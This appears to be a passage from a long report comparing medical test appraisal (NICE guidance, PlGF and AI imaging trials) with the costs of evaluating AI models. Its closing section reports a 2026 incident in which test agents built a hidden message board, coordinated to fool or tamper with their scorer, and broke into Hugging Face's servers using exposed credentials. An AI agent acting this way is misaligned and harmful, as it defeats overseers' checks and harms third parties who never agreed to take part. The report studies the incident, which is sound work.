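| Women analysed | 1,019 | 2,219 |
| Women diagnosed with pre-eclampsia | 360 (35%) | 315 (14%) |
| Days to diagnosis, without and with the result | 4.1 and 1.9 | 7 and 8 |
| Adjusted ratio of times | 0.36 (0.15 to 0.87) | 0.92 (0.56 to 1.49) |
| Mothers with a bad outcome, without and with | 5% and 4% | 38% and 32% |
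| Adjusted ratio | 0.32 (0.11 to 0.96) | 1.01 (0.76 to 1.36) |
| Babies with a bad outcome, without and with | 14% and 15% | 44% and 48% |
| Adjusted ratio | 1.45 (0.73 to 2.90) | 1.03 (0.89 to 1.21) |

A ratio below 1 favours the test, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data. For mothers and babies, the British figures are odds ratios and the Irish figures are risk ratios.

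The main outcome in the British trial was the time to diagnosis, and doctors who saw the PlGF result made the diagnosis about two days sooner. Faster diagnosis is only an intermediate step, at about the third of Fryback and Thornbury's six levels. The evidence that mothers benefited is much weaker, because it rests on 46 women with severe complications, 24 whose doctors could not see the result and 22 whose doctors could. The most serious events were two eclamptic fits, two strokes and a cardiac arrest, all in the group whose doctors could not see the result. Duhig and colleagues warn that the reduction in severe complications could be due to chance.

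In the Irish trial, adjusting for hospital and date removes the apparent benefit, a fall from 38% to 32% in the share of mothers with a bad outcome. In the British trial, adjustment makes the apparent benefit larger, lowering the odds ratio for severe complications from about 0.70 to 0.32. Both results therefore depend heavily on how the statisticians accounted for time.

### Why the results may differ

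The two trials defined a bad outcome differently, but this is probably not the main reason their results differed. About 87% of the Irish mothers with a bad outcome had at least one severely high blood pressure reading, which the British team did not count as a severe complication. When Hayes-Ryan and colleagues applied the British trial's definition to their own data, they still found no benefit, with a ratio of 1.10 (0.79 to 1.52).

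The Irish women were also less likely to have pre-eclampsia, and more of them had joined the trial because the baby seemed small. PlGF is less informative when the baby is small but the mother's blood pressure is normal. The Irish team reported suspected growth restriction in about 55% of women, against 16% in Britain, and NICE's committee later repeated the comparison. But the 55% covers only the 1,357 Irish women with a recent scan. Suspected growth restriction was recorded for 33% of all the Irish women analysed, which is still twice the British share.

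The Irish trial was also too small for its purpose. The team planned to recruit 4,000 women to detect a one-fifth reduction in bad outcomes for mothers, but enrolled only 2,313. They couldn't extend the trial, partly because the test kits had a fixed expiry date. The confidence interval runs from a 24% reduction to a 36% increase, so the trial cannot rule out the benefit it was designed to find.

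Doctors' behaviour may also have mattered. Hayes-Ryan and colleagues report that the PlGF results matched the severity of the disease but did not seem to improve outcomes by changing how doctors managed it. They did not measure whether doctors followed the advice. Their finding is close to the case Snowsill raised, in which an accurate test leaves patients no better off.

### What NICE did with the trials

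In May 2016, before either trial had started, NICE (2016) recommended two PlGF-based tests for ruling out pre-eclampsia between the 20th and 35th weeks of pregnancy. It did not recommend them for diagnosing the condition, because it feared that doctors would take a worrying result as a diagnosis and deliver babies unnecessarily early. Accuracy studies could not settle this because they do not measure how doctors act on results.

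The 2022 guidance removed the restriction. NICE's *Recommendations* cover four tests, which can be used to rule pre-eclampsia in as well as out until the end of the 37th week of pregnancy. NICE also tells doctors not to use the tests to decide whether to offer a planned early birth.

NICE's *Committee discussion* cites PARROT, PARROT Ireland and INSPIRE, a trial of 370 women at one British hospital. In all three, pregnancies lasted about as long with the test as without it. PARROT Ireland is strong evidence for this, because its confidence interval for the test's effect on the average date of birth runs from about four days earlier to two days later. PARROT Ireland found no benefit for mothers, but its evidence on timing helped to remove the main objection to wider use of the test.

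The committee found "some evidence" of benefit to the mothers' own health, with considerable uncertainty. Its clinical experts pointed out that the Irish trial had recruited fewer women than planned, but the British trial had fewer than half as many women as the Irish one. The Irish team had asked NICE to wait until researchers had pooled the individual records from both trials. The committee cited no such analysis when it explained its decision.

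The committee still needed a decision model. It sent the first one back, partly because the assessors had taken usual care from a different trial for each test. In the revised model, the tests usually saved money and added QALYs. The results were less favourable when the modellers left out the effects on babies, which the committee considered uncertain.

NICE was probably right to lift the 2016 restriction, since the trials had addressed the reason for it. The case that testing prevents serious harm to mothers is weaker.

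NICE limited the recommendation to one test per episode of suspected pre-eclampsia and asked for research on repeating it. In 2024, Hurrell, Webster and colleagues reported PARROT-2, a trial of 1,253 women, in *Repeat placental growth factor-based testing*. Stillbirth, early death or admission to a neonatal unit occurred in 31.2% of pregnancies when doctors saw the repeat results and in 27.8% when they did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the team advised against routine repeat testing, which a modeller might easily have assumed would help.

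### AI in breast screening

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography, randomised individual women and was large enough to measure fairly rare outcomes. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

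Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for about 106,000 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. These include the cancers that screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The team set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher. The upper end of the confidence interval is 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met that standard, but it did not show that AI support reduced interval cancers.

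Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, also reports earlier results, in which radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Radiologists could spend the time they saved on other patients, a benefit at Fryback and Thornbury's sixth level that an accuracy study would not measure.

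The value of the additional detection is less clear. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI support, most of the extra cancers would therefore presumably have been found at a later screening round, or never. The sensitivity figure cannot separate these possibilities, because every additional cancer found at screening raises it, including any that would never have caused harm. The expert panel is more favourable, noting that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but only later screening rounds can show how many of these women benefited from an earlier diagnosis.

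Kristina Lång, one of the trial's authors, told ecancer, a cancer news site, that researchers still needed to study later rounds and cost-effectiveness. Economists have modelled AI-supported screening in several countries, with conflicting results:

- In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, AI-assisted reading saved money and added QALYs over a lifetime. Screening itself cost slightly more, and the savings came from finding cancers earlier.
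- *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, a British model, favours replacing one or both human readers with AI. Adding AI to two human readers produced the largest health gain but was not cost-effective.
- *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, an American model, added AI to three-dimensional mammography. It gained about 3 QALYs per 1,000 women for an extra $936,430, or roughly $303,000 per QALY.

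AI that replaces some of a radiologist's work can pay for itself through the time saved, while AI added to existing work has to justify its cost through better health. MASAI provides good evidence for the workload savings but much less evidence for the lifetime benefits of earlier detection, which the Swedish model relies on for its long-term savings.

### What even a good trial misses

Trials are poor at measuring rare harms. No woman in PARROT whose doctors could see the test result had a stroke, but that group had only 573 women, so the true rate could still have been as high as one in 190. Bleeding in a premature baby's brain is also rare, and NICE's committee concluded that the trials left the test's effect on it uncertain. A trial large enough to settle such questions might cost more than the answer is worth.

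Trials also end too early to measure some outcomes. Interval cancers within two years are informative, but screening aims to prevent deaths from breast cancer, which can occur much later.

The test may also change before the trial ends. MASAI used version 1.7 of its AI system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but it did no better on interval cancers. In MASAI, the top score determined whether a second radiologist read the mammogram, so an update could change radiologists' work as well as the software's accuracy. Nobody could repeat a trial of 106,000 women for every update, so health agencies have to judge when a new version is similar enough to the old one.

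### Randomising an AI evaluation regime

It isn't clear that anyone has tested an AI evaluation regime this way. Experiments that give an AI model to some people and not others can show whether the model helps people do harm, but they don't measure what developers and governments do with the findings. A trial of the regime would have to randomise whether testing and acting on the results are required.

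Researchers could adapt the stepped-wedge design. Suppose a government has 40 departments and agencies, each launching about one AI system or major update a month. It wants independent testers to check every system before launch, and any system that fails must be repaired first. The government probably couldn't introduce this rule everywhere at once, so it could draw lots for the order. All 40 would spend one quarter under the old rules, and then five would switch each quarter until all had switched. The trial would last 27 months and cover about 1,080 launches, half of them under the new rule.

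The testers would examine every system from the first day. Before a department switched, they would keep its results sealed, as the machines did in PARROT. Comparing the two phases would show the effect of the results and the rule, and the sealed results would show how often a system that failed the test went on to cause trouble. Researchers would count confirmed incidents in the six months after launch, such as leaks of personal data or wrongly refused benefits. They would also record staff time, days of delay and what the public lost by waiting. A panel that did not know which departments had switched would judge the incidents, because departments under the new rule might look harder for problems and report more.

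If 10% of launches normally led to an incident and the regime halved that, the trial would need about 430 launches under each rule and would have 540. The surplus allows for some similarity between systems from the same department, though perhaps not enough. AI systems would also change a good deal in 27 months, so the testers should be free to update their tests. The trial would then evaluate the rule rather than a fixed set of questions.

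The same design would not work for rare disasters. If one launch in 1,000 caused serious harm and the regime halved that rate, the trial would need about 47,000 launches under each rule to detect the difference. The most powerful models also come from only a few developers, whose products reach people everywhere. A model that one company releases without testing can harm customers of a company that tests carefully, which would make the two groups harder to compare. A trial of PlGF testing avoids this problem because a test in one hospital does not affect the patients of another.

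Sealing the results creates a further problem. If the testers found that a system could help someone attack a power grid, they could not keep that secret to preserve the control group. An independent panel would need the power to unseal the most serious results and stop the launch. But this would protect the control group from the dangers that the testing regime is meant to prevent, so the trial could not measure how much harm the regime averts in those cases.

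## What NICE committees have decided, and which effects on the health service they counted

NICE publishes its committees' decisions and reasons, so outsiders can check how appraisal works in practice. When a committee has a credible cost per QALY, it mostly follows the threshold. Quite often it has no credible figure and has to decide how much uncertainty the NHS should accept.

### Decisions and the threshold

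Health economists reviewed all 30 evaluations that NICE's diagnostics programme had published before March 2018. In eight, the committee concluded that it did not have enough evidence to decide. The other 22 involved 91 decisions, because one evaluation can cover several tests, or the same test in several groups of patients. The committee recommended the test in 52 cases, rejected it in 15 and restricted it to research in 24.

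The reviewers compared each decision with the ICER that the committee considered most plausible. Of the 91 decisions, 67 (73.6%) were consistent with a threshold of £20,000 per QALY. Some of the other 24 may also have been within NICE's rules, since £20,000 was the bottom of its threshold range.

The reviewers also counted the other considerations that committees mentioned, which they called decision-modifying factors. These concerned patients, the health service and doubts about the evidence. When committees refused a test that cost less than £20,000 per QALY, they had usually listed more factors in favour of the comparator than they did for tests they approved. Above £20,000, approved and refused tests had similar numbers of factors. The factors therefore help to explain why committees refuse tests that look like good value, but not why they approve some expensive ones. A count is a crude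 measure, though, because one serious worry can outweigh five minor advantages. Committees also write their reasons to justify a decision, so a long list of drawbacks may partly result from the refusal.

*The NICE Diagnostics Assessment Programme* (McNally and Edwards, 2024) covers the 23 pieces of guidance published between June 2019 and June 2024, one of which NICE terminated early. Of the other 22, one gave full support, 11 gave partial support and ten gave none. In six of the 11, the committee approved only some of the products. In the other five, it limited the test to certain settings or patients, or asked for more research as a condition of use.

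McNally and Edwards conclude that most of the technologies did not get a positive recommendation. This can be consistent with the figure of 12 out of 22, because one piece of guidance can cover a dozen products and approve two or three.

The main reason was a lack of clinical data. Assessors had built new economic models for 20 of the 22 topics, but cost-effectiveness remained uncertain in ten, and eight of those got no support. Cost-effectiveness was reasonably clear in only two of the ten outright refusals. In this period, committees seem to have rejected far more tests for missing evidence than for a high cost per QALY.

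### Staff time, queues and set-up costs

A new test can affect a hospital well beyond the patients who take it. NICE's current rules require the scope, set at the start of an assessment, to describe any new equipment or changes in working practices the test would need. The scope can also list outcomes such as waiting times. Assessors then measure the effects in physical units, such as days in hospital or GP visits, and multiply them by standard prices.

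Suppose a hospital takes 17,000 chest X-rays a year and buys software that saves the radiologist two minutes on each. That frees about 567 hours, worth £34,000 if an hour costs £60. But if the software's false alarms send an extra 2% of patients for a CT scan, a more detailed X-ray, those 340 scans at £100 each also cost £34,000. They cancel the saving, and the hospital still has to pay for the software.

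Standard prices can also be misleading. £100 may be about right if the CT scanner has free slots, but if it is fully booked, every extra scan delays somebody else's, and the price does not include the harm to that person. The 567 hours are worth £34,000 only if the radiologists have something useful to do with them. NICE wants assessors to include the health benefits of shorter waits in the model where they can, for example by estimating how many fewer patients would reach an advanced stage of disease while waiting. They should also include the harm from longer waits.

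Set-up costs are awkward because hospitals pay them before anyone benefits. For a test that requires new ways of working, NICE suggests rerunning the model with higher initial costs to see whether the conclusion changes. Even a cheap test with an excellent ICER can produce more referrals than clinics can handle. NICE can separately estimate how the guidance would affect spending and capacity across the NHS.

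Some effects cannot be expressed in QALYs or pounds. Assessors must list these, report any figures they have in other units, and discuss how the effects might change health and resource use. The committee must consider how large these effects are and whether including them would raise or lower the ICER. This is better than ignoring them, but it leaves a lot to the committee's judgement, and two committees could give very different weight to the same paragraph about overworked radiologists.

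### AI for chest X-rays

When NICE first appraised AI for chest X-rays, nobody had measured these effects. GPs order chest X-rays for patients with symptoms such as a persistent cough, mostly to rule out lung cancer. Reports can take a long time because hospitals don't have enough people to read the images. Some software can move suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, so those patients might have a CT scan sooner, perhaps on the same day. A radiologist or a specially trained radiographer still reads every image.

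NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023) covered 14 products, and the assessors found no evidence for ten of them. Their first search found no accuracy studies that definitely covered patients referred by GPs. A wider search brought the total to 11 studies, six of specialists using the software and five of the software alone. All 11 used old images, and only one clearly covered patients referred by GPs. Some excluded poor-quality X-rays or very small nodules, the cases where a radiologist might want help.

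Only two studies measured how well the software helped to detect lung cancer itself. Both tested a product that is no longer sold in the UK. Two studies measured reading time, partly in laboratory-like conditions, and neither suggested that the software made reading faster. No study measured the time to a CT scan or a diagnosis, although shortening that time was the main reason for wanting the software.

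The committee worried that false alarms would overload CT departments and frighten patients, and that a radiologist might look less carefully at an X-ray the software had marked as normal. The assessors had rough figures for hospitals' set-up costs and annual fees but no evidence on savings. They outlined an economic model but did not run it, and calculated only the software's cost over five years.

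NICE restricted the products to research. Hospitals that already had the software could keep using it, provided they evaluated it properly and a clinician reviewed every image. Clinical experts said that junior doctors have to reach a minimum standard before they may report chest X-rays, but that no equivalent benchmark existed for the software.

### The trial NICE was waiting for

The committee named one trial that might provide useful evidence, LungIMPACT, which had begun two months before the guidance came out. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's results for 93,326 X-rays at five NHS trusts. The trial tested qXR, one of the ten products for which NICE's assessors had found no evidence. On randomly chosen days, the software sent an alert so that staff could report abnormal X-rays first. On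 the other days, staff got no alert but could still see the software's findings when they read the image.

| Median time from X-ray to | Without alerts | With alerts | Ratio of average times (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.87) |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02) |
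| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days | 0.98 (0.83 to 1.16) |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days | 1.00 (0.84 to 1.19) |

Reports arrived about 13 hours sooner, but patients did not get a diagnosis or treatment significantly sooner. The CT figures include many scans unrelated to the original X-ray, so the median time to CT is longer than the time to diagnosis. When the team counted only scans within 14 days, the median was eight days in both groups.

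UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, quotes its principal investigator: "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." Patients still had to wait for a CT appointment, a clinic slot and a meeting of specialists. Under NHS guidelines, patients should have a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 scans in the whole trial took place that quickly. An earlier and much smaller study by members of the same team changed both the reading and what happened after it. Radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent patients straight for a CT scan, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

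The trial also gives some idea of how much work false alarms create. The software and the final report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found nothing that needed action in 21,511, about four-fifths, and something that did in the other 4,994. The article's abstract gives this last figure as 6,750, which appears to include the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. Staff said they could dismiss most false alarms quickly.

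Some of the alarms may still have been useful. In 53 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, the software had flagged the X-ray but the report was normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days for those whose X-ray was flagged and reported as abnormal. The software's main value may therefore be in catching cancers that would otherwise be missed, which LungIMPACT was not designed to measure. The trial compared two ways of using the software and had no group without it, because staff could see the software's findings on every day of the trial.

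Without waiting for an answer, the government announced funding on 11 June 2026 to put chest X-ray AI in every NHS trust in England by 2029 (Digital Health, *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS*, 2026). Half of the trusts already had it. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* calls the technology proven and cites early data in which radiologists analysed scans in an average of four days, compared with eight for the most complex cases before. But LungIMPACT had just found that faster reports do not necessarily lead to faster diagnoses, so it is hard to call the technology proven on the basis of reporting times.

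In July 2026, NICE still recommended more research on the same products. Digital Health's *NICE announces National HealthTech Access Programme* (2026) reports that ministers have also referred the topic to NICE's new funded route for tests and devices, subject to further evidence. When NICE can only advise, the government can still buy a product before it is appraised.

### AI for stroke scans

Stroke software had similarly weak evidence, but NICE was more generous. When a clot blocks an artery in the brain, doctors can try to dissolve it with a drug (thrombolysis) or pull it out through a thin tube (thrombectomy), and both treatments are urgent. The software analyses CT scans to help doctors choose the treatment, and can also send the images quickly to specialists at another hospital.

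NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to help clinical decision making in stroke* (2024) covers 13 products. For nine of them, NICE's assessors found no published studies that met their criteria. In their first review, the assessors found 15 accuracy studies, all of which tested the software alone, although in practice a doctor always reads the scan too. In another study, the software failed to process 20 of 176 scans.

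Seven studies compared time to treatment before and after hospitals introduced the software. Most found that treatment started sooner afterwards. But hospitals were also changing their stroke care in other ways. The studies also included only patients whose scans were positive, so they could not show whether patients with a missed clot waited longer. The committee thought that image sharing might account for much of the improvement. If so, a hospital could perhaps get the same benefit from a better way of sharing images.

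The assessors had no data on doctors using the software, so they asked clinical experts to estimate how accurate doctors would be with and without a hypothetical average product. They modelled only one of the three uses that NICE was considering, choosing patients for thrombectomy from scans of the brain's arteries. The model included ambulance journeys and time on a stroke unit for patients with false alarms. Experts pointed out that checking those scans also takes up doctors' time.

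In the model, the software needed to increase thrombectomies only slightly to be cost-effective, even if it also produced more false alarms. Two studies suggested that thrombectomies had increased, though neither could show that the software caused the increase. The committee concluded that the software was plausibly cost-effective.

By then, 99 of the 107 stroke units in England already had AI software, and a national NHS report had recommended making it more widely available. NICE paused publication of its guidance for talks with the NHS programme behind that report. The committee then decided that telling hospitals to stop using the software would not be appropriate. It allowed them to use e-Stroke, RapidAI and, from May 2024, Viz while researchers gathered more evidence, and restricted the other products to research. NICE added Viz once the product had a high enough class of regulatory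 approval.

The two decisions can be reconciled because thrombectomy helps the patients who need it so much that a few more procedures can justify many false alarms, whereas chest X-ray software could use up CT capacity without making any diagnosis earlier. But nearly every stroke unit had already installed the stroke software, and this clearly influenced the committee. That gives companies a reason to sell as widely as they can before NICE reaches a decision.

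Early adoption also makes it harder to find out whether the software works. The assessors warned that its wide use limited some kinds of high-quality research, and suggested using stored radiology reports instead. An AI evaluation regime could have the same problem if every developer adopted it before anyone had recorded what happened without it.

### Approval on condition of more evidence

NICE now has a regular procedure, called early use (previously early value assessment), for products that look promising but have little evidence. The committee considers whether the product could plausibly meet an important need at a reasonable cost, and whether the NHS could manage the risks in the meantime. This standard is much lower than the one for routine use. The chest X-ray software still failed the earlier version of this procedure, because the committee could not tell whether the benefits would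 outweigh the risks.

Before the committee meets, NICE checks whether studies could resolve the main uncertainties within three years, the normal limit. If the committee approves the product, NICE publishes a plan describing the evidence it will need. Companies must organise and fund the studies. NICE contacts them after six months to check that they have started, asks about progress after a year, and expects a report every year from then on. It can withdraw the recommendation if a company stops cooperating, if a serious safety concern arises or if the studies will not answer the essential questions. At the end, NICE appraises the product again.

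The arrangement makes sense when a product is likely to help and easy to remove. Patients benefit sooner, and researchers can study the product in ordinary hospitals. But each company must arrange research that could end its own sales, and after three years the hospitals may have reorganised their work around the product. NICE sensibly tells hospitals to consider the coming review when they negotiate contracts and licence fees, but a short contract does not make it easier to retrain staff.

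### When the product changes

The software can also change within three years. The products in both AI appraisals use fixed algorithms that do not learn from a hospital's own scans, but manufacturers release new versions.

NICE also suggests using switching values for products that change quickly, so that the guidance can state how well later versions must perform to remain cost-effective. At its higher cut-off, the invented blood test has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and a net benefit of £430 per person. The net benefit would reach zero if sensitivity fell to 37% with specificity unchanged, or if specificity fell to about 74% with sensitivity unchanged.

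Separate minimums are not enough, however. A new version with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80% would meet both of them, but its net benefit would be:

0.10 × 0.6 × £10,000 − 0.90 × 0.2 × £3,000 − £100 = £600 − £540 − £100 = −£40

The guidance would have to set a limit on sensitivity and specificity combined. In this example, 1,000 × sensitivity + 2,700 × specificity must be at least 2,800, with both written as decimals. This is still a low standard, because it compares the new version with treating nobody. If sensitivity fell to 60% and specificity stayed at 90%, the test would pass with a net benefit of £230 per person, £200 less than the version it replaced.

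### How much other agencies accept without a trial

NICE is fairly willing to rely on linked evidence. In the stroke appraisal, the committee said direct data on deaths and disability would be useful but not essential, and in the chest X-ray appraisal it accepted linked evidence for any future model.

Australia's Medical Services Advisory Committee (MSAC), which advises the government on public funding for tests and procedures, also accepts linked evidence. It prefers studies that follow patients from the test to their outcomes, and uses linked evidence when such studies are missing or inadequate. Assessors must then support each link and show that the patients in the different studies are similar enough for the links to be combined.

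Germany has tended to require more evidence. Its Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) examined PET scans for several cancers and repeatedly found the benefit to patients unproven, because few suitable studies had compared care with and without the scan. A test with good accuracy data but no outcome trial therefore has a better chance of being recommended in England or Australia. The German approach protects patients from decisions based on models that turn out to be wrong, but it can delay useful tests for which nobody will pay for a large trial.

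### The complaint about delay and missing data

Companies often find even NICE's approach too demanding. McNally and Edwards, who work for the consultancy Costello Medical, object that NICE does not specify what evidence it requires. They argue that clearer requirements would stop the agency from using its limited resources on products with little chance of support. This criticism is fair because a small company can't plan a suitable study without knowing what evidence NICE requires. NICE's *Accelerating innovation* says the agency has commissioned an outside group to produce a framework explaining how NICE makes decisions and what evidence it prefers.

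The appraisal itself also takes more than six months, even when the assessment is short. NICE typically needs about 10 weeks to settle the scope and another 12 to 30 weeks for the assessment, depending on the amount of evidence and the modelling required. It then holds at least one committee meeting, normally consults on the draft for three weeks, and gives stakeholders three weeks to challenge the final text. NICE can also pause the process to wait for a study to finish. Early-use appraisals are usually quicker.

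But producing the evidence usually takes much longer than appraising it. LungIMPACT took about 32 months from its first X-ray to publication. A faster committee would not remove other obstacles either. The UK government's *AI to be trialled at unprecedented scale across NHS screening* reports that 90% of AI tools remain stuck in pilots because trusts rely on temporary IT systems, and each trust has to start testing from scratch.

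The claim that NICE demands data nobody could have is less convincing. In both AI appraisals, researchers had not properly tested whether doctors who use the software read scans from the relevant patients better than doctors who don't. A company could test that with stored scans and a group of doctors, without following anyone for years. NICE would then accept a model for the later steps.

LungIMPACT also shows that a large trial can be practical. The researchers randomised days instead of patients and used records that hospitals already kept. They did not have to ask each patient for consent, though patients could opt out, and only one did. The trial's result supported NICE's caution.

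The complaint is stronger when there are many similar products. NICE does not normally let evidence on one product count in favour of another unless it is assessing them as a class or the committee has a strong reason. This stops a company from relying on a competitor's research, but it could mean 13 separate studies for 13 chest X-ray products, and each product might change before its study ends. Woznitza and colleagues think their finding about alerts probably applies to other chest X-ray software, because the obstacles lay in the hospitals and most of the cancers were on X-rays that the software had flagged. If NICE agrees, a dozen companies could avoid repeating the trial, but its result would not give the NHS a reason to buy their alerts.

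## Accounts of what AI evaluation costs

A health economist costs a medical test by listing the resources it uses, measuring the quantities, multiplying them by prices and recording who pays. The same method works for AI evaluation, but researchers have published computing costs in some detail, staff costs in much less detail, and the cost of accidents during testing hardly at all.

### Computing

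Much of the public data comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project that tests AI agents under standard conditions. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from a research group called the EvalEval Coalition, puts the leaderboard's cost at about $40,000. The money paid for 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). That is less than $2 a run, or roughly $500 to test one model on one benchmark.

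The $40,000 paid for one attempt at each task, and agents are inconsistent. On one benchmark of customer-service tasks, the success rate can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent must succeed at the same task in all eight attempts. Running every task eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost to about $320,000.

Repeating a test matters even more when looking for dangerous abilities. If a model can carry out an attack on one attempt in ten, a single attempt will miss that ability nine times out of ten, but eight independent attempts would reveal it 57% of the time.

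Researchers have made question sets much cheaper to run by using fewer questions. Differences between models often show up in a small share of the questions, so a well-chosen sample ranks the models in nearly the same order as the full set. One team cut a set of 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. This approach works much less well for agent tests. Each task is a long series of steps, so even one can be expensive. Outcomes also vary between attempts, and dropping tasks leaves fewer results to average out that variation.

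| Type of test | Example | Cost of testing one model or agent | How far researchers have shortened such tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions with fixed answers | HELM, 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 | 100 to 200 times |
| Agent tasks | GAIA, questions that need web searches and other tools | $8 to $2,829 | 2 to 3.5 times |
| Tasks in which the agent trains AI models | MLE-Bench, 75 data-science competitions | about $5,500 | No general method |

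The last column lists savings that preserve the ranking of models. Savings may be smaller under a regime that holds back dangerous models, because that decision depends on whether a model crosses a fixed threshold, which a ranking does not show.

The cost also depends on how long testers let an agent work, which they usually limit by capping the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, raised the cap on hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. This increased the length of the tasks that the best models could reliably complete from about two hours of a human expert's time to about 14. A task that would take a person a week can use billions of tokens.

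At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, a run of 2.5 million tokens costs $12.50, a run of 50 million costs $250 and a run of a billion costs $5,000. If each run used a billion tokens, eight attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $4 million. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier likewise expects thorough and timely evaluation to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

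In the net-benefit formula for a medical test, the test's cost and sensitivity are separate inputs. In AI evaluation, the two are closely linked, because a tester who saves money by stopping early will miss the abilities that take longest to show. Those abilities also become cheaper to use over time. Cottier reports that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. Even at the slowest rate, an attack that costs $5,000 in a test today would cost about $560 a year later.

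### Staff, human baselines and secrets

Someone also has to check that the test works. On the original version of the customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. On two of the leaderboard's other benchmarks, faults in the test environment affected roughly 40% of runs. To find such problems, skilled people have to read the records of what agents did, and the $40,000 does not include their wages.

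Testers often need human results for comparison. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, created RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks. One pass through it costs $140 to $840 in computing. METR also collected 71 attempts by human experts. If each attempt took the full eight hours allowed, at an assumed $150 an hour, they would cost about $85,000 in total. METR can reuse these human results for every later model, so a health economist would spread their cost over everyone who benefits, as with a hospital's new scanner.

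Some AI evaluations depend on secret information that is expensive to buy. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes a request to EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp's chief executive said the company would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy it. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any model was tested. Buying them is also awkward for a safety tester, because the public remains exposed while the flaws stay secret.

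Public bodies have the largest published staff budgets. AISI reports funding of £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 ministers announced an additional £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Only part of this money pays for testing, since the institute also advises government, studies safeguards and funds outside researchers. To take invented figures, if £40 million a year went on testing 40 models, each model would cost £1 million to test, far more than the computing bill for most of the benchmarks above. An appraisal would need the actual testing budget and number of models tested.

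The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Even if it pays nothing for them, every hour it uses is unavailable to other scientists, as with a fully booked CT scanner. A developer testing its own model likewise gives up whatever else its chips could have done, and the price it charges customers is only a rough guide to the value of that other work.

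Outside testers usually depend on developers to grant access voluntarily. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release, and they often share a single connection with a usage limit. These limits reduce the developer's costs, including any cost of delaying release, but make the test less likely to find a problem.

### Harm done by testing

The cost of an AI test includes its side effects, as it does for a medical test. In the summer of 2026, AI tests had serious side effects on people and companies that had not agreed to take part.

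On 8 July OpenAI began a series of experiments with ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can exploit software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered how to leave messages for others. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files.

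The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers that ExploitGym required. But they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had cheated, so much of the traffic on the board was about how to fool or tamper with the scorer. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

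On 10 July an agent found working login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, exposed on the internet. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked. The next day hundreds of them stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. By the afternoon they could run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and they then moved further into its systems. About 700 agents took part in all. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside the task and unethical. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, by which time many runs had ended and the break-in had revealed little about the scorer.

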